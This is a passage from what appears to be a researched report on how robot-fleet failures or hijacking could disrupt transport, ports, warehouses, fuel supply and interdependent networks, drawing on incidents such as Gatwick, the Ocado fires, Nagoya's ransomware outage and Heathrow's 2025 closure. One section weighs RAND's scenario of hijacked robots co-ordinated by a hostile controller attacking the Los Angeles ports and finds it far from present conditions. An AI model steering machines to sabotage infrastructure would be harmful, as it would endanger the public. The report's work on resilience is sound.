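Drone sightings can close an airport without a collision, and perhaps even when no drone is present. The most disruptive case so far was at Gatwick, near London, in December 2018.

| Airport | Length of closure | Known disruption | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatwick, December 2018 | About 33 hours | About 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers | No drone and no culprit |
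| Copenhagen, September 2025 | Nearly 4 hours | About 20,000 passengers | Could neither confirm nor rule out drones |
| Oslo, September 2025 | A few hours | Unclear | Could neither confirm nor deny the sighting |
| Munich, October 2025 | Several suspensions | 17 departures and nearly 3,000 passengers on the first night | No immediate culprit |
| Berlin, November 2025 | Nearly 2 hours | Unclear | Police couldn't immediately find the drone a witness had reported |

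Police considered many witnesses at Gatwick credible, but nobody ever found a drone, according to DroneDJ's *Drones, paranoia, and panic* (2025). The passenger figure for Copenhagen comes from Chatham House's *A 'Drone Wall' is needed for Europe* (2025), and Euronews reported the findings from Oslo, Munich and Berlin. Drone sightings near Brussels's two main airports also led to short closures on 6 and 10 November 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Drone Incursions in Belgium Spark Probes, NATO-EU Response*.

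Denmark investigated its drone reports most thoroughly. Its prime minister initially called the incidents the most serious attack yet on Danish infrastructure, and police said a capable actor was probably responsible. Nine months later, police closed the case without a suspect, according to The Straits Times' *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (2026). ABC Color's *La Policía no halla pruebas de que drones provocaran cierre del aeropuerto* (2026) reports that people across the country reported more than 7,000 incidents within days and that police confirmed drones in none of them, though they admitted they had lacked the right equipment to detect any. The armed forces, which had soldiers' observations and technical data, concluded that drones had flown over military sites several times that September. Some of the reported drones were therefore probably real,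 but there is no proof that any of them closed the airport.

The Dutch newspaper Trouw reviewed about 60 drone sightings in 11 countries from August to November 2025 and found that only four involved confirmed Russian drones, in Poland, Romania and Moldova, according to The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025). Witnesses sometimes mistook stars and helicopters for drones, NL Times reported.

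An airport can be right to close over a reported drone that turns out to be a star. Suppose a crash would cost 1,000 times as much as an evening's closure. Closing then costs less on average than staying open whenever the chance of a crash is above 1 in 1,000, and nearly all closures will be false alarms even if the airport judges every sighting correctly. Powers to bring drones down would not prevent these false alarms, but better detection would let controllers dismiss false sightings within minutes. Danish police have since bought detection equipment and trained officers to use it.

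As with the power grid, a fleet would matter mainly if it appeared in many places on the same evening. Even then, the 7,000 Danish reports suggest that public alarm can produce much of the same effect with hardly any machines, because people think they see them once news coverage prompts them to look up.

### Railways

A train can't steer round an obstacle, so damage at one point can stop a whole line. On 26 July 2024, hours before the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics, saboteurs damaged equipment on three of France's high-speed lines, and railway workers interrupted an attempt on a fourth. The state railway company, SNCF, estimated that about 800,000 passengers would face disruption over the weekend. Many trains still ran, but on slower lines and up to two hours late. Repair crews worked through the weekend, and normal service returned three days after the attack.

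A more violent attack in Poland caused smaller losses. In November 2025 an explosion damaged the line from Warsaw to Lublin, which also carries supplies towards Ukraine. Trains used the neighbouring track during the repair, which took days at most. Other damage elsewhere on the line forced a train with 475 passengers to stop suddenly. Nobody was seriously hurt. Polish prosecutors accused two Ukrainian citizens of carrying out the sabotage for Russian intelligence and said both had left for Belarus.

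The French attack caused more disruption because it hit several lines on one night. A group of people carried it out without robots, in a week when the network's owner had good reason to be on guard. A hijacked fleet would have difficulty doing the same, because few mobile robots work beside railway tracks. Most inspection robots are drones or small machines that only observe the track.

Blocking trains can be even easier. In August 2023, unauthorised stop signals halted about 20 trains in north-west Poland. The trains stopped safely, as designed, and traffic resumed within hours. The incident was a smaller version of what happened in Wuhan, except that railway signals protect a stopped train by holding back the one behind it.

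Some railways are more automated than cars, while others are hardly automated at all. Dozens of cities have metro lines with no driver on board, usually on closed tracks that people and vehicles can't cross. The mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless ore trains over hundreds of kilometres of its own railway in Western Australia. On ordinary main lines, where trains of many kinds share the track and cross roads, nearly every train still has a driver, even where a computer controls its speed. Driverless trains follow fixed rules, and general AI would add little to them. A fault in the control centre could stop a whole metro line, but the trains couldn't leave their rails to do damage elsewhere.

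### One ship and the port of Baltimore

On 26 March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost power as it left Baltimore and drifted into a support of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. Most of the bridge collapsed, killing six road workers who were on it. The crew's distress call gave police just enough time to stop other traffic from entering the bridge. In November 2025 US accident investigators traced the power failure to a single loose wire. They also criticised the lack of protection around the bridge's supports, which dated from a time when ships were much smaller.

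Wreckage from the accident closed the main shipping channel. Salvage crews needed about 11 weeks to clear it fully, though they opened narrower channels for some ships sooner. The accident also destroyed the road bridge across the harbour, and Maryland expects to open a new one in late 2030, at a cost of $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion. Until then drivers can use two tunnels, but lorries with dangerous cargo can't go through them and have to take a long detour.

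The *Dali* case shows how much harm one large moving object can do in the wrong place, although nobody attacked the ship and no robot was steering it. A driverless taxi weighs about two tonnes and can be pushed out of the way by two people, while a loaded container ship can weigh more than 100,000 tonnes. If large ships ever operate without crews, a software fault on one in a narrow channel could be far more serious than the same fault in 100 cars.

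Crewless cargo ships still seem some way off. Merchant ships have had autopilots for a century, but these mostly hold a course in open water. A large ship still carries a crew of about 20 and usually takes on a local pilot to enter port. The best-known attempt to do without a crew is the *Yara Birkeland*, a small electric container ship that began carrying fertiliser along a short stretch of the Norwegian coast in 2022. Its owner planned to remove the crew in stages. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations body that sets shipping rules, has scheduled its first binding code for autonomous cargo ships for 2032. Until then, a hijacker would face a crew that can take back manual control, provided the ship still has power.

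### How each kind of transport does on the five tests

| | Access | Concentration | Restoration time | Fallback | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | Open to everyone, and driverless cars already have permission to use them | Low in a street grid, high at bridges and tunnels | Hours if blocked, years if a major bridge falls | Other streets, human drivers, public transport | Quickly to ambulances, fire crews and buses |
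| Air | Drones can fly over the fence | High, since a few runways handle most flights | Hours to reopen, longer to move stranded passengers | Other airports, and trains for short trips | To other airports through late aircraft and crews |
| Rail | Long open tracks, but few robots near them | High on busy lines and at junctions | Hours if blocked, days in France and Poland | Neighbouring tracks, slower lines, buses | Along the line, and to freight |
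| Sea | Few robots on the water, and crews on board | High in port channels | 11 weeks in Baltimore | Other ports, if they have room | To factories and shops, over days or weeks |

Of the four transport modes, only roads already have large numbers of capable mobile robots operating among the public with nobody on board. That makes roads the most exposed to a fleet-wide failure today, although the failures so far have been short and traffic has recovered. The effect on emergency services deserves more attention than the traffic jams, because delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes may kill somebody, while delaying 10,000 drivers by 20 minutes each is mostly a nuisance. An average delay across the city would hide this difference.

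Airports are easy to reach, and a few simple machines, or even a false sighting of one, can disrupt them. Their exposure depends more on how fast they can check a sighting than on how good robots become. Railways can reroute trains wherever there is a second track or an older line, so a saboteur has to damage several lines to cause serious disruption, as the French attackers did.

A blocked port channel can take far longer to reopen than a blocked road, railway or runway, but shipping gives people the most time to react. A ship bound for a closed port may be days away, and its owner can send it to another port. Most of Baltimore's container traffic went to neighbouring ports within weeks. That worked because only one port had closed. If several ports on the same coast had closed together, ships would have had to wait at sea or sail much further, and the ports still open would soon have run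 out of room.

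## Ports, warehouses and fuel storage

Most imported goods reach a shop or factory through one container port and one or two large warehouses, and most petrol passes through a refinery and a depot of storage tanks. Companies rely on a few big hubs because cranes, robots and tanks are expensive and only pay for themselves when they are busy. They also hold little spare stock because it ties up money and space, so customers can notice within days when a hub stops. Delays continue after the hub restarts, while it clears the backlog that arrived during the stoppage.

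### Why a backlog outlasts the closure

Suppose a port normally handles 10,000 containers a day and can reach 12,000 at full stretch. It closes for five days while ships keep arriving, so 50,000 containers are waiting when it reopens. Each day's new arrivals then take up 10,000 of the 12,000 places. That leaves 2,000 a day for the backlog, which takes 25 days to clear. If *a* is the normal daily traffic, *m* the maximum and *D* the length of the closure in days, the time needed to clear the backlog is

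*T* = *aD* / (*m* − *a*).

If staff handle containers in order of arrival, one that arrives as the port reopens waits more than four days because 50,000 are ahead of it.

Recovery time depends heavily on spare capacity. A port that could reach 15,000 containers a day would catch up in 10 days, while one that could manage only 10,500 would need 100. The busiest and most efficient hubs are therefore the slowest to recover. Working by hand helps, even if it is slow. If staff could handle 4,000 containers a day during the closure, the backlog would be 30,000 and take 15 days to clear.

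Real backlogs can be shorter than this, because some ships go elsewhere, or longer, because cranes in a full yard have to move several containers to reach one. A port can also build up a backlog without closing. *Terminal Automation in Southern California* (Nacht and Henry, 2022) describes how a surge in imports and pandemic disruption left ships queueing for months at Los Angeles and Long Beach. More than 100 were waiting in early 2022.

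The same arithmetic applies to warehouses, except that much of a supermarket's backlog turns into lost sales. Unlike a factory, which will usually wait for its parts, a family won't wait 25 days for groceries.

### Where the robots are

Transport and logistics has more robots inside its buildings than any other essential service. It accounted for nearly half of the professional service robots sold in 2025 that the International Federation of Robotics counted. Amazon alone has more than a million robots and about 1.58 million employees, some of whom work outside its warehouses, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026). Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) reports that the company expects to more than double its number of robot arms this year.

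Smaller companies often buy a complete system. In AutoStore's, robots run along the top of a dense stack of boxes and lift out the ones an order needs. AutoStore has 2,000 sites worldwide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How an army of rolling robots acts as Santa's little helpers* (2026). One site, in Torrance, California, has 170 robots and nearly 100 human workers. North American warehouses ordered almost 18,000 robots in the first half of 2026, 2% more than a year earlier, but the value of the orders rose by 7%. PYMNTS's *Warehouses Buy Robots and Hire Workers at Once* (2026) suggests that buyers may be choosing more capable machines.

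Ports have automated much less than warehouses. Three of the 12 container terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach use some automated equipment (Justie, Koonse and colleagues, *Automation and the Future of Dockwork*). About 50 terminals worldwide, a small minority, were automated in 2021, and China has since opened more. But port machines are far stronger than warehouse robots. At one Los Angeles terminal, driverless carriers four storeys high take containers to automated cranes, which stack them and later load them onto lorries (Fortune, 2018).

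Hardly any of these machines has general AI:

| Machine | Work | How it decides what to do |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Hercules and Titan | Carry shelves to workers | Follow a grid, while separate AI models plan the traffic |
| AutoStore robots | Fetch boxes from a stack | Follow a grid |
| Amazon's Proteus | Moves carts of up to almost 400 kg | Finds its own way among people, but only moves carts |
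| Amazon's Sparrow and Vulcan | Pick up single items | AI recognises the items, and Vulcan also has a sense of touch |
| Automated port carriers and cranes | Move and stack containers | Carry out orders from a central program |

BTW Media warns against treating Amazon's million robots as one kind, because mature drive units that move on a grid and arms that reach into crowded shelves by touch differ greatly in how independently they work. Proteus, the most mobile, was in the loading areas of only 25 US sites in June 2026. A new version is meant to accept instructions in ordinary language and set its own priorities and routes. It was still in Amazon's laboratories that month, and the company plans to introduce it in Europe in the first half of 2027.

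Progress towards more general machines has been uneven. Amazon gave up on Blue Jay, a robot with several arms that could handle about three-quarters of the types of item Amazon stored, less than six months after launching it. This was partly because of cost and difficulty fitting it into warehouse work, according to BGR's *Amazon Quietly Abandoned Its Robot Innovation*. General AI may assist warehouse managers before it controls the robots. AWSInsider (2025) describes an assistant that Amazon was testing in Tennessee, which uses live data from the building to warn managers of problems before they spread.

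For now, a flaw affecting one of these fleets would be much more likely to stop work than to send robots out to attack something. A robot on a grid can't leave it, and many of Amazon's mobile robots work in areas closed to people. These barriers can also make it harder to step in when something goes wrong, as firefighters found in England in 2019.

### Two fires at Ocado

Fires destroyed one robotic warehouse of the British online supermarket Ocado and forced it to slow down another for months. Neither fire involved an attacker or general AI.

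| | Andover, February 2019 | Erith, July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| What started it | An electrical fault while a robot was charging | A collision between three robots |
| Damage | The whole building | Less than 1% of the robots' grid |
| Normal output | 30,000 orders a week | Up to 150,000 orders a week |
| Losses | About £100 million, and about 370 jobs | About 300,000 orders, worth £35 million |
| Full recovery | About two and a half years | Four and a half months, by the company's forecast |

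More than 500 robots worked at Ocado's Andover warehouse, on top of storage grids that were not designed for people to enter. According to Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019), the fire began at 1.41 a.m. and the detection system failed to detect it. An engineer saw it about half an hour later. Staff tried to put it out and switched the sprinklers off for five minutes, and nobody called the fire service until an hour after the fire had started. By then it was deep in the grid, where crews couldn't reach it. Seven fire services fought it for four days but could not save the building.

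The robots' fault was small, and a quicker emergency call might have saved the warehouse. But the design that made the warehouse efficient had also removed the aisles where people might have fought the fire or rescued stock. Staff could do no work by hand at Andover, so Ocado had to rely on its other sites and a temporary centre. Andover had provided 10% of Ocado's capacity, according to the BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* (2019). Ocado then fitted more smoke detectors at its other warehouses, put heat sensors on its robots and removed their plastic lids. The replacement building was fully working by August 2021, according to the BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire* (2021).

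Those changes probably helped at Erith, in south-east London, where about 100 firefighters attended the fire (Bateman, 2021, *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*). Within three days staff were using the site as a depot for groceries packed at other warehouses, and within a week the robots were filling orders again. Yet Ocado Group forecast in its *Ocado Retail Q3 Trading Statement* (2021) that full capacity would not return until the end of November. It attributed the remaining gap to extra safety measures it had chosen to keep, so for most of that time caution limited the warehouse more than damage did. A fleet-wide fault could have a similar effect, because an operator may not want to run all its robots at full speed the day after they misbehave.

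Other warehouses took on extra work, but the 300,000 orders still lost were equal to two weeks of Erith's maximum output. Customers could shop at other supermarkets, so this was a commercial loss and not a food shortage. The outcome would be different in a town where every supermarket depended on the same make of robot.

### The Nagoya outage

At about 6.30 a.m. on 4 July 2023, ransomware stopped the computer system that all five container terminals at Nagoya, Japan, shared. The cranes and ships were undamaged, but the terminals closed their gates to lorries because they needed the system to keep track of containers. The last terminal reopened 59 hours and 45 minutes later, according to Japan's transport ministry, whose committee published its final report in January 2024.

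Staff kept loading and unloading ships from printed lists. Thirty-seven ships were late, by up to about 24 hours, but reportedly none skipped the port. About 20,000 containers couldn't enter or leave on time, and Toyota paused work at four sites that handled parts. Dockers coped because some of them remembered how the port had worked before computers. The committee recorded a warning that planning to do everything by hand would be unrealistic. The dockers who remember the old methods will have retired in ten or twenty years. If a port hasn't trained replacements by then, a similar outage could stop it from loading and unloading ships as well as from moving containers through its gates.

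Restoring the data took about two days, but staff then had to fix a fault between two parts of the system and check the records against the containers in the yard. The ministry dates normal operation from 7 July, but the backlog may not have cleared by then. With the spare capacity of the imaginary port above, clearing it would take about 12 days. Lloyd's List's *Japan's largest port Nagoya gradually resumes operation after hacker attack* reported that Toyota planned to stop a packing line on 7 July, the day after the terminals reopened.

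The committee recommended that the government check the security of terminal systems before licensing the companies that use them. It also wanted seaports added to Japan's official list of critical infrastructure, which already included airports and railways. The government added seaports in March 2024.

The Nagoya stoppage is a better guide to a robot stoppage than either fire, although no robot caused it. Five terminals stopped together because one shared system failed, and a fleet of robots that relied on a shared system could stop in the same way. If driverless carriers and cranes had done all the quayside work, printed lists would have been useless.

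### Warehouse stoppages in 2025 and 2026

No warehouse robot failure as large as the one at Andover has come to light in the past two years. Walmart's problems are more typical. The Israeli news site Ynet, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in October 2026 that small wheeled robots at more than a dozen of the retailer's sites were often out of service and couldn't handle heavy goods such as large bags of dog food. Even routine stops could spread through a building. About 5% of the robots that Symbotic supplies for many of Walmart's distribution centres were under repair at any time in recent months, down from just under 10% last year. AutoStore's robots at Torrance do much better, with 99.7% uptime (in a fleet of 170, an average of half a robot would be out of action), but their work is much simpler.

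Disruptions to the software that warehouses rely on have caused larger stoppages. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud service disrupted thousands of companies for most of a day, and workers at some Amazon warehouses reported that managers had told them to wait until the systems came back. Earlier that year, a cyberattack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer stopped its online clothing orders for more than six weeks. Its shops stayed open, with staff doing some of the computers' work by hand, but the company expected to lose about £300 million in profit.

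In a survey by the software company Synergy Logistics, nearly half of the organisations reported that software or connection failures had left automated equipment idle. FreightWaves' *Warehouses face $100K-hour downtime risk as cloud outages mount* puts the cost of a stoppage at $5,000 to $100,000 an hour. Synergy sells software that keeps a warehouse running when the cloud fails, so it benefits if customers worry. Its chief operating officer, Brian Kirst, says partial failures can do more harm than complete ones. Staff know to switch to their fallback when everything stops, but if only one part stops, they may spend hours wondering which of the others they can still trust.

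### Fuel storage

Fuel depots have few robots, and most of those only do inspections. Any machine that works where flammable vapour may be present has to meet strict rules on sparks and heat, which exclude most robots on sale. The danger comes from the fuel itself, because a single accident can destroy both the stock and its storage.

In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot, north of London, overflowed after its safety instruments failed, and the vapour exploded. The fire spread to more than 20 tanks and burned for days. The accident injured 43 people but killed nobody, probably because it happened early on a Sunday morning. It cost about £1 billion, and Heathrow Airport had to ration jet fuel because much of its supply came through the depot.

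Fuel can also run short without a fire. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carried almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast, shut its pipeline for about five days after ransomware infected its business computers. Thousands of filling stations ran dry, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and some were still empty a week after the pipeline restarted.

Governments keep larger reserves of oil than of most other goods. International Energy Agency members that are net oil importers must hold reserves equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Much of this is crude oil, which doesn't help motorists if the refinery that would process it is damaged.

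### RAND's scenario for Los Angeles and Long Beach

In one scenario from RAND's warning about hijacked robots, the robots attack these two ports and the surrounding area. Vermeer and colleagues expect such an attack to put the 1 million people who live or work there at direct risk, damage a significant share of US capacity to refine and distribute petroleum, and disrupt a third of the country's container capacity. The 1 million figure is the number of people exposed, not a forecast of deaths, and the researchers don't specify how long the disruption would last.

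The assumption about containers holds today. Justie and colleagues put Los Angeles and Long Beach's combined share of US containerised imports at more than 30%, and Nacht and Henry put it at roughly 40%. Other ports could not take over that much. If they handle the remaining two-thirds of the country's containers and can each fit in 20% more, like the port in the earlier example, they could absorb 13% of the national total. The other 20%, three-fifths of the cargo from Los Angeles and Long Beach, would have to wait.

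A labour dispute caused a closure on that scale in 2002, when ports along the whole US West Coast shut for about ten days. The backlog took months to clear. The closure was expensive, but the country didn't run out of essentials. However, the dispute was peaceful, and the cranes and roads were ready for use when it ended. Fire or explosions could keep a port shut for much longer.

The claim about fuel applies more to the region than to the country, since the refineries around Los Angeles make up only about a twentieth of US capacity. One of them stopped refining in late 2025, after RAND's paper came out. That reduces the share of national capacity at risk but makes California more dependent on the remaining refineries.

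RAND's assumption about the attackers is much further from present conditions. The scenario requires many strong machines of several kinds that can move freely and act together under one hostile controller. The strongest robots at the ports work inside three terminals, and those at Long Beach follow routes built into the asphalt, according to a Bloomberg (2015) report from shortly before the terminal opened. Growing numbers of driverless taxis and meal-delivery robots move around Los Angeles, but they are much less powerful than port machinery. No one has shown that an AI can co-ordinate such a mixture of machines in a real city.

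The shortage of repair staff that Vermeer and colleagues expect also looks distant, because automation has so far increased the need for such staff. Ynet reported that Walmart's automated warehouses now spend more on mechanical and electrical engineers than on wages for less skilled workers. Judging by what happened at Nagoya, a shortage of people who can run a hub without its computers will probably come sooner.

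### Exposure of ports, warehouses and fuel depots

Warehouses are more exposed to robot access than any other part of critical infrastructure, because their owners already let thousands of robots work there. Most of these robots can do little except carry things around one building. Ports have fewer robots, but they are heavy enough to kill people and wreck equipment. The robots allowed into fuel depots are mostly small machines with cameras and sensors.

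Ports are the most concentrated of these facilities. A retailer with nearly 200 distribution centres, such as Walmart, can lose one with little effect on the country's food supply. The online grocer Ocado was much more exposed, because its Erith warehouse could handle 150,000 orders a week, some of them for another supermarket, when Ocado's own customers were placing about 338,000.

**Restoration time** ranged from less than three days at Nagoya to two and a half years at Andover, depending mainly on whether anything had burned. For a hub, restoration time understates the disruption because customers keep waiting until the backlog clears. In the worked example, a five-day closure caused 30 days of delays.

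The best fallback for a warehouse is another warehouse that doesn't run on the same failed software. Staff can work by hand if there is room to walk between the shelves, but a dense robot grid leaves no such room. Ports can keep some ships moving using paper records while they still have staff who know how, and fuel companies can draw on reserves if the pipelines and depots that distribute them are intact.

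Disruption at a hub spreads more slowly than a power grid failure, and managers usually have hours or days to redirect goods. How much time they have depends on stocks. A clothes shop can sell its existing stock for weeks, while a car factory that receives parts several times a day may have to stop its line the same day.

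## How one failure spreads to water, communications and other services

The San Francisco blackout stalled driverless taxis without damaging them, because it disabled or overloaded the traffic lights, mobile network and remote workers they depended on. Most essential services depend on others in similar ways:

| Kind of dependence | How a failure passes on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical supply | Electricity, fuel, water or parts stop arriving | Heathrow rationed jet fuel after the Buncefield depot burned |
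| Data | Signals, records or orders stop arriving | Nagoya's terminals closed their gates when they lost their container system |
| Shared location | One event damages services that stand side by side | The Baltimore bridge collapse closed a road and a shipping channel |
| Shared staff | Several services need the same few specialists | Berlin needed repair crews from Hamburg and Austria |

A precaution against one kind of dependence may do nothing about another. A second power cable helps if the first one breaks, but not if both run through the same burning tunnel. Dependence on shared staff is especially easy to overlook, because a company that calls its contractor once a year has little reason to ask who else would be calling in a disaster. Robots can add all four kinds of dependence. A fleet needs electricity and data, its machines may all charge in one building, and it becomes shared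 staff if it takes over repairs for several companies.

### Two networks that need each other

A communications network needs electricity and a power grid needs control signals, so a failure in either can come back to where it started. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, worked out what this could do to a pair of networks in a deliberately simple model. Each network consists of points joined by random links, and each point needs one partner in the other network. The cascade runs as follows:

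1. Some points in the first network fail, and their partners in the second fail with them.
2. Points that have lost their connection to the main body of their own network stop working, and so do their partners.
3. Those losses cut off more points in the other network, and step 2 repeats until no more fail.

Let *k* be the average number of links per point. A single network keeps a connected core if more than 1/*k* of its points survive the initial failure, but a pair of interdependent networks needs more than 2.4554/*k* to survive. With four links per point, a single network can lose almost 75% of its points and keep a connected core, while a pair can lose only about 39%.

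The pair also collapses much more suddenly than a single network. With four links per point, if 38% of the points fail at the start, the cascade stops with about 37% of each network still working. If 40% fail, practically nothing is left, whereas a single network would still have 53% working. In the pair's larger cascade, the working share falls to 53%, 43%, 39% and 36% in the first four rounds. The losses then shrink to about 1.5 percentage points a round, at which point an operator might reasonably think the worst was over, before growing again until the core vanishes in the 15th round.

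Hubs, the few points with very many links, usually help a single network survive random failures. They are less reliable when two networks depend on each other, because a hub fails if its partner in the other network does, and that partner may have hardly any links.

### Why real networks may hold up better

*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the model with Italy's national blackout of September 2003. The illustration assumes that each communications server drew its power from the nearest power station, and is not a record of what happened that night. The actual blackout began with the loss of lines that import electricity from Switzerland.

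Their other results are more useful because they account for points that don't need a partner, such as those with emergency power in real networks. The collapse was still abrupt when 80% of the points in each network depended on the other, but when only 10% did, the networks declined gradually, much as a single network does.

The simple model also leaves out that grids are connected to communications networks so that they can be controlled. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) included this control. It simulated power flows in a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 points, made 5% of them fail at random, and varied how many had a link to the communications network. More links made the grid more robust, whether the communications equipment had reliable batteries or could fail where customers had lost power.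 This was because the control centre could see overloads and reduce supply or demand before they spread.

More links did harm only in a third version, in which generators and customers dropped off the grid as soon as their communications failed. Korkali and colleagues call this unrealistic, since engineers try to avoid such designs. Their communications network was partly invented (a copy of the grid with a tenth of its links moved), and they tested random failures rather than attacks. Still, their result is probably a better guide to well-run grids than Buldyrev's.

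Operators can also give priority to the communications equipment they need to control the grid. *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* (Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay, 2014) presents a method that identifies which failures are already unavoidable, then redirects the remaining power so that no line overloads and the communications equipment that is still connected keeps running. In many simulated cases, the results were nearly the best possible.

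### The Heathrow closure of March 2025

At 11.21 p.m. on 20 March 2025, a transformer at the North Hyde substation in west London disconnected and caught fire. A spare took over automatically, so nobody lost power at first. But the fire damaged the neighbouring transformer, and 28 minutes later the protection equipment disconnected that one and the spare together. That cut off 71,655 homes and businesses, including part of Heathrow Airport, according to the *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) by NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system.

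Police found no evidence of sabotage. In 2018, the transformer's owner, National Grid, had recorded a warning of an imminent fault but hadn't acted on it. The two damaged transformers stood side by side, without the distance or fire barriers that newer standards call for, so one fire caused both to fail, and the spare could replace only one.

Heathrow's generators kept the runway lights and essential safety systems working, but some terminals and shared systems had no power. Managers closed the airport at 1.11 a.m. Heathrow has three independent electricity supplies, and the other two worked all night. But each normally serves different parts of the airport, and engineers had to switch the affected areas over by hand, which they expected to take 10 to 12 hours. All the terminals had power by 10.56 a.m. and the rest of the site by 2.23 p.m. Staff then had to check the safety systems before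 letting passengers in.

Heathrow was shut for 18 hours, according to Business Travel News Europe's *Heathrow made right decisions in response to power outage review finds*. Airlines cancelled more than 1,300 flights, according to IET's *Heathrow blackout traced to long standing unaddressed substation fault*, and controllers diverted another 121. Airport Industry-News' *Kelly Review published investigating Heathrow’s closure* puts the number of affected passengers at about 200,000, while Travel Weekly's *Kelly Review into Heathrow shutdown says airport made right decisions* gives 270,000. The airport was fully open by the next morning, but air travel was disrupted for days, according to the UK government's *NESO’s North Hyde report*.

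Most of Heathrow's neighbours recovered much sooner. The local network company reconnected about 42,000 customers within an hour, and nearly all the rest by 12.24 p.m. The fire also affected a hospital, four doctors' surgeries and about 15 sets of traffic lights. Nobody reported harm to patients, and the roads and railways were fairly quiet because it was late.

Heathrow commissioned its own review from Ruth Kelly, a former transport secretary. Airport Industry-News reports that she called the closure "the only reasonable option", though some terminals could have reopened slightly earlier. The airport had known that losing one supply would stop flights but considered such a loss very unlikely. According to an explanation quoted in Travel Weekly's *Analysis Heathrow vindicated over shutdown for now*, the problem came from 75 years of piecemeal development and had "no immediate fix".

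NESO was more critical. It found no evidence that Heathrow had rehearsed the sudden loss of one supply, and concluded that switching faster between its three supplies would at least have shortened the closure. It also found that the grid companies, itself included, hadn't known how losing one supply would affect the airport. Britain's network operators don't know which of their customers the government classes as critical, and in June 2025 the government had not finished mapping how failures could spread between sectors.

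NESO recommended that critical sites with several supplies consider ways to switch quickly between them. An independent audit of equipment at 20 substations followed. Ofgem's *National Grid Electricity Transmission* reports that the audit found National Grid's practices good overall, but that the regulator asked the company to review and improve five areas.

### When backup power runs out

If an outage lasts *R* hours and the backup lasts *B*, the service stops for *R* − *B* hours, or not at all if *B* is larger. Suppose a waterworks has enough generator fuel for 72 hours and the power is off for 120. Its pumps stop for the last 120 − 72 = 48 hours, unless a lorry brings more fuel. If a reservoir on a hill holds another 12 hours of water, the taps are dry for only 36 of those hours.

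The waterworks needs another 48 hours of fuel, but a three-day tank that was full at the start has no room for that much until the waterworks has run on it for 48 hours. A single delivery therefore has to arrive on the third day. If a region has 60 such waterworks and a lorry can visit six a day, the region needs 10 lorries that day. It also needs open roads, a depot that can pump fuel without mains electricity, and drivers whom nobody else has hired. If a stalled fleet blocks the roads that day, all 60 waterworks can run out of fuel within hours of one another.

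### Water, communications and data centres

| Service | What it needs | Who needs it | Usual backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water and sewage | Electricity, treatment chemicals, remote monitoring | Homes, hospitals, fire crews, some power stations and data centres | Generators, stored water |
| Communications | Electricity, cables, data centres | Emergency services, shops, grid operators, robot fleets | Batteries, generators, other networks |
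| Data centres | Electricity, cooling, cables | Banks, hospitals, shops, robot makers' cloud services | Generators, copies at other sites |

Water systems usually fail slowly because they store water, but they can be slow to recover. In January 2025 a brief power failure at the main waterworks in Richmond, Virginia, led to flooding that disabled equipment, and the city's residents had to boil their tap water for five days. Lorries can bring drinking water to a city, but they can't bring enough to flush its toilets or supply its fire hydrants. Water companies have fewer alternative routes than electricity companies because water is heavy and most pipe networks are local.

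Communications can fail in minutes and disrupt other services that depend on them. In July 2022, an error during a network upgrade at Rogers, a large Canadian telecoms company, cut off more than 12 million customers for about a day. Debit-card payments failed across the country, and some people couldn't reach emergency services. Many of Rogers' own staff also lost service because they relied on the network they were trying to repair.

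Data centres usually have good backup power. Three large ones lost their supply in the North Hyde fire and kept running on their own generators. The network company asked them to keep their demand very low until it had returned a transformer to service, so their backup power also made it easier to supply other customers. Generators don't help when the data centre itself is on fire, as happened in the Gulf in 2026.

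### The Amazon data centres damaged in 2026

In early March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain with a nearby strike. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported on 3 March that Amazon expected a long recovery. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reported that banking apps and company systems in the region went down, and that firefighting water caused further damage.

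Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, separate sites that back one another up in case of a local fire or power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes how the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so the standard backup plans failed. In April the disruption of a second zone in Bahrain took that whole region offline.

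Hindustan Times reported that more than six months later, over 130 services were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, and Amazon had restored only five in each. On 15 September Amazon said it could no longer recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Most customers had already moved elsewhere, some of them using backups.

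Amazon was still replacing equipment in the UAE in late October and planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). The UAE is considering spreading a huge planned AI campus across several sites. It has also let some organisations move data abroad, despite its generally strict rules about where domestic companies keep it. Such rules protect data from foreign governments, but they can also leave every copy exposed to the same attack.

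These drones were a state's weapons, not hijacked robots. But if a robot manufacturer ran its cloud service from one region, similar damage there could cut it off from robots in cities that nobody had attacked.

### If robots take over the repairs

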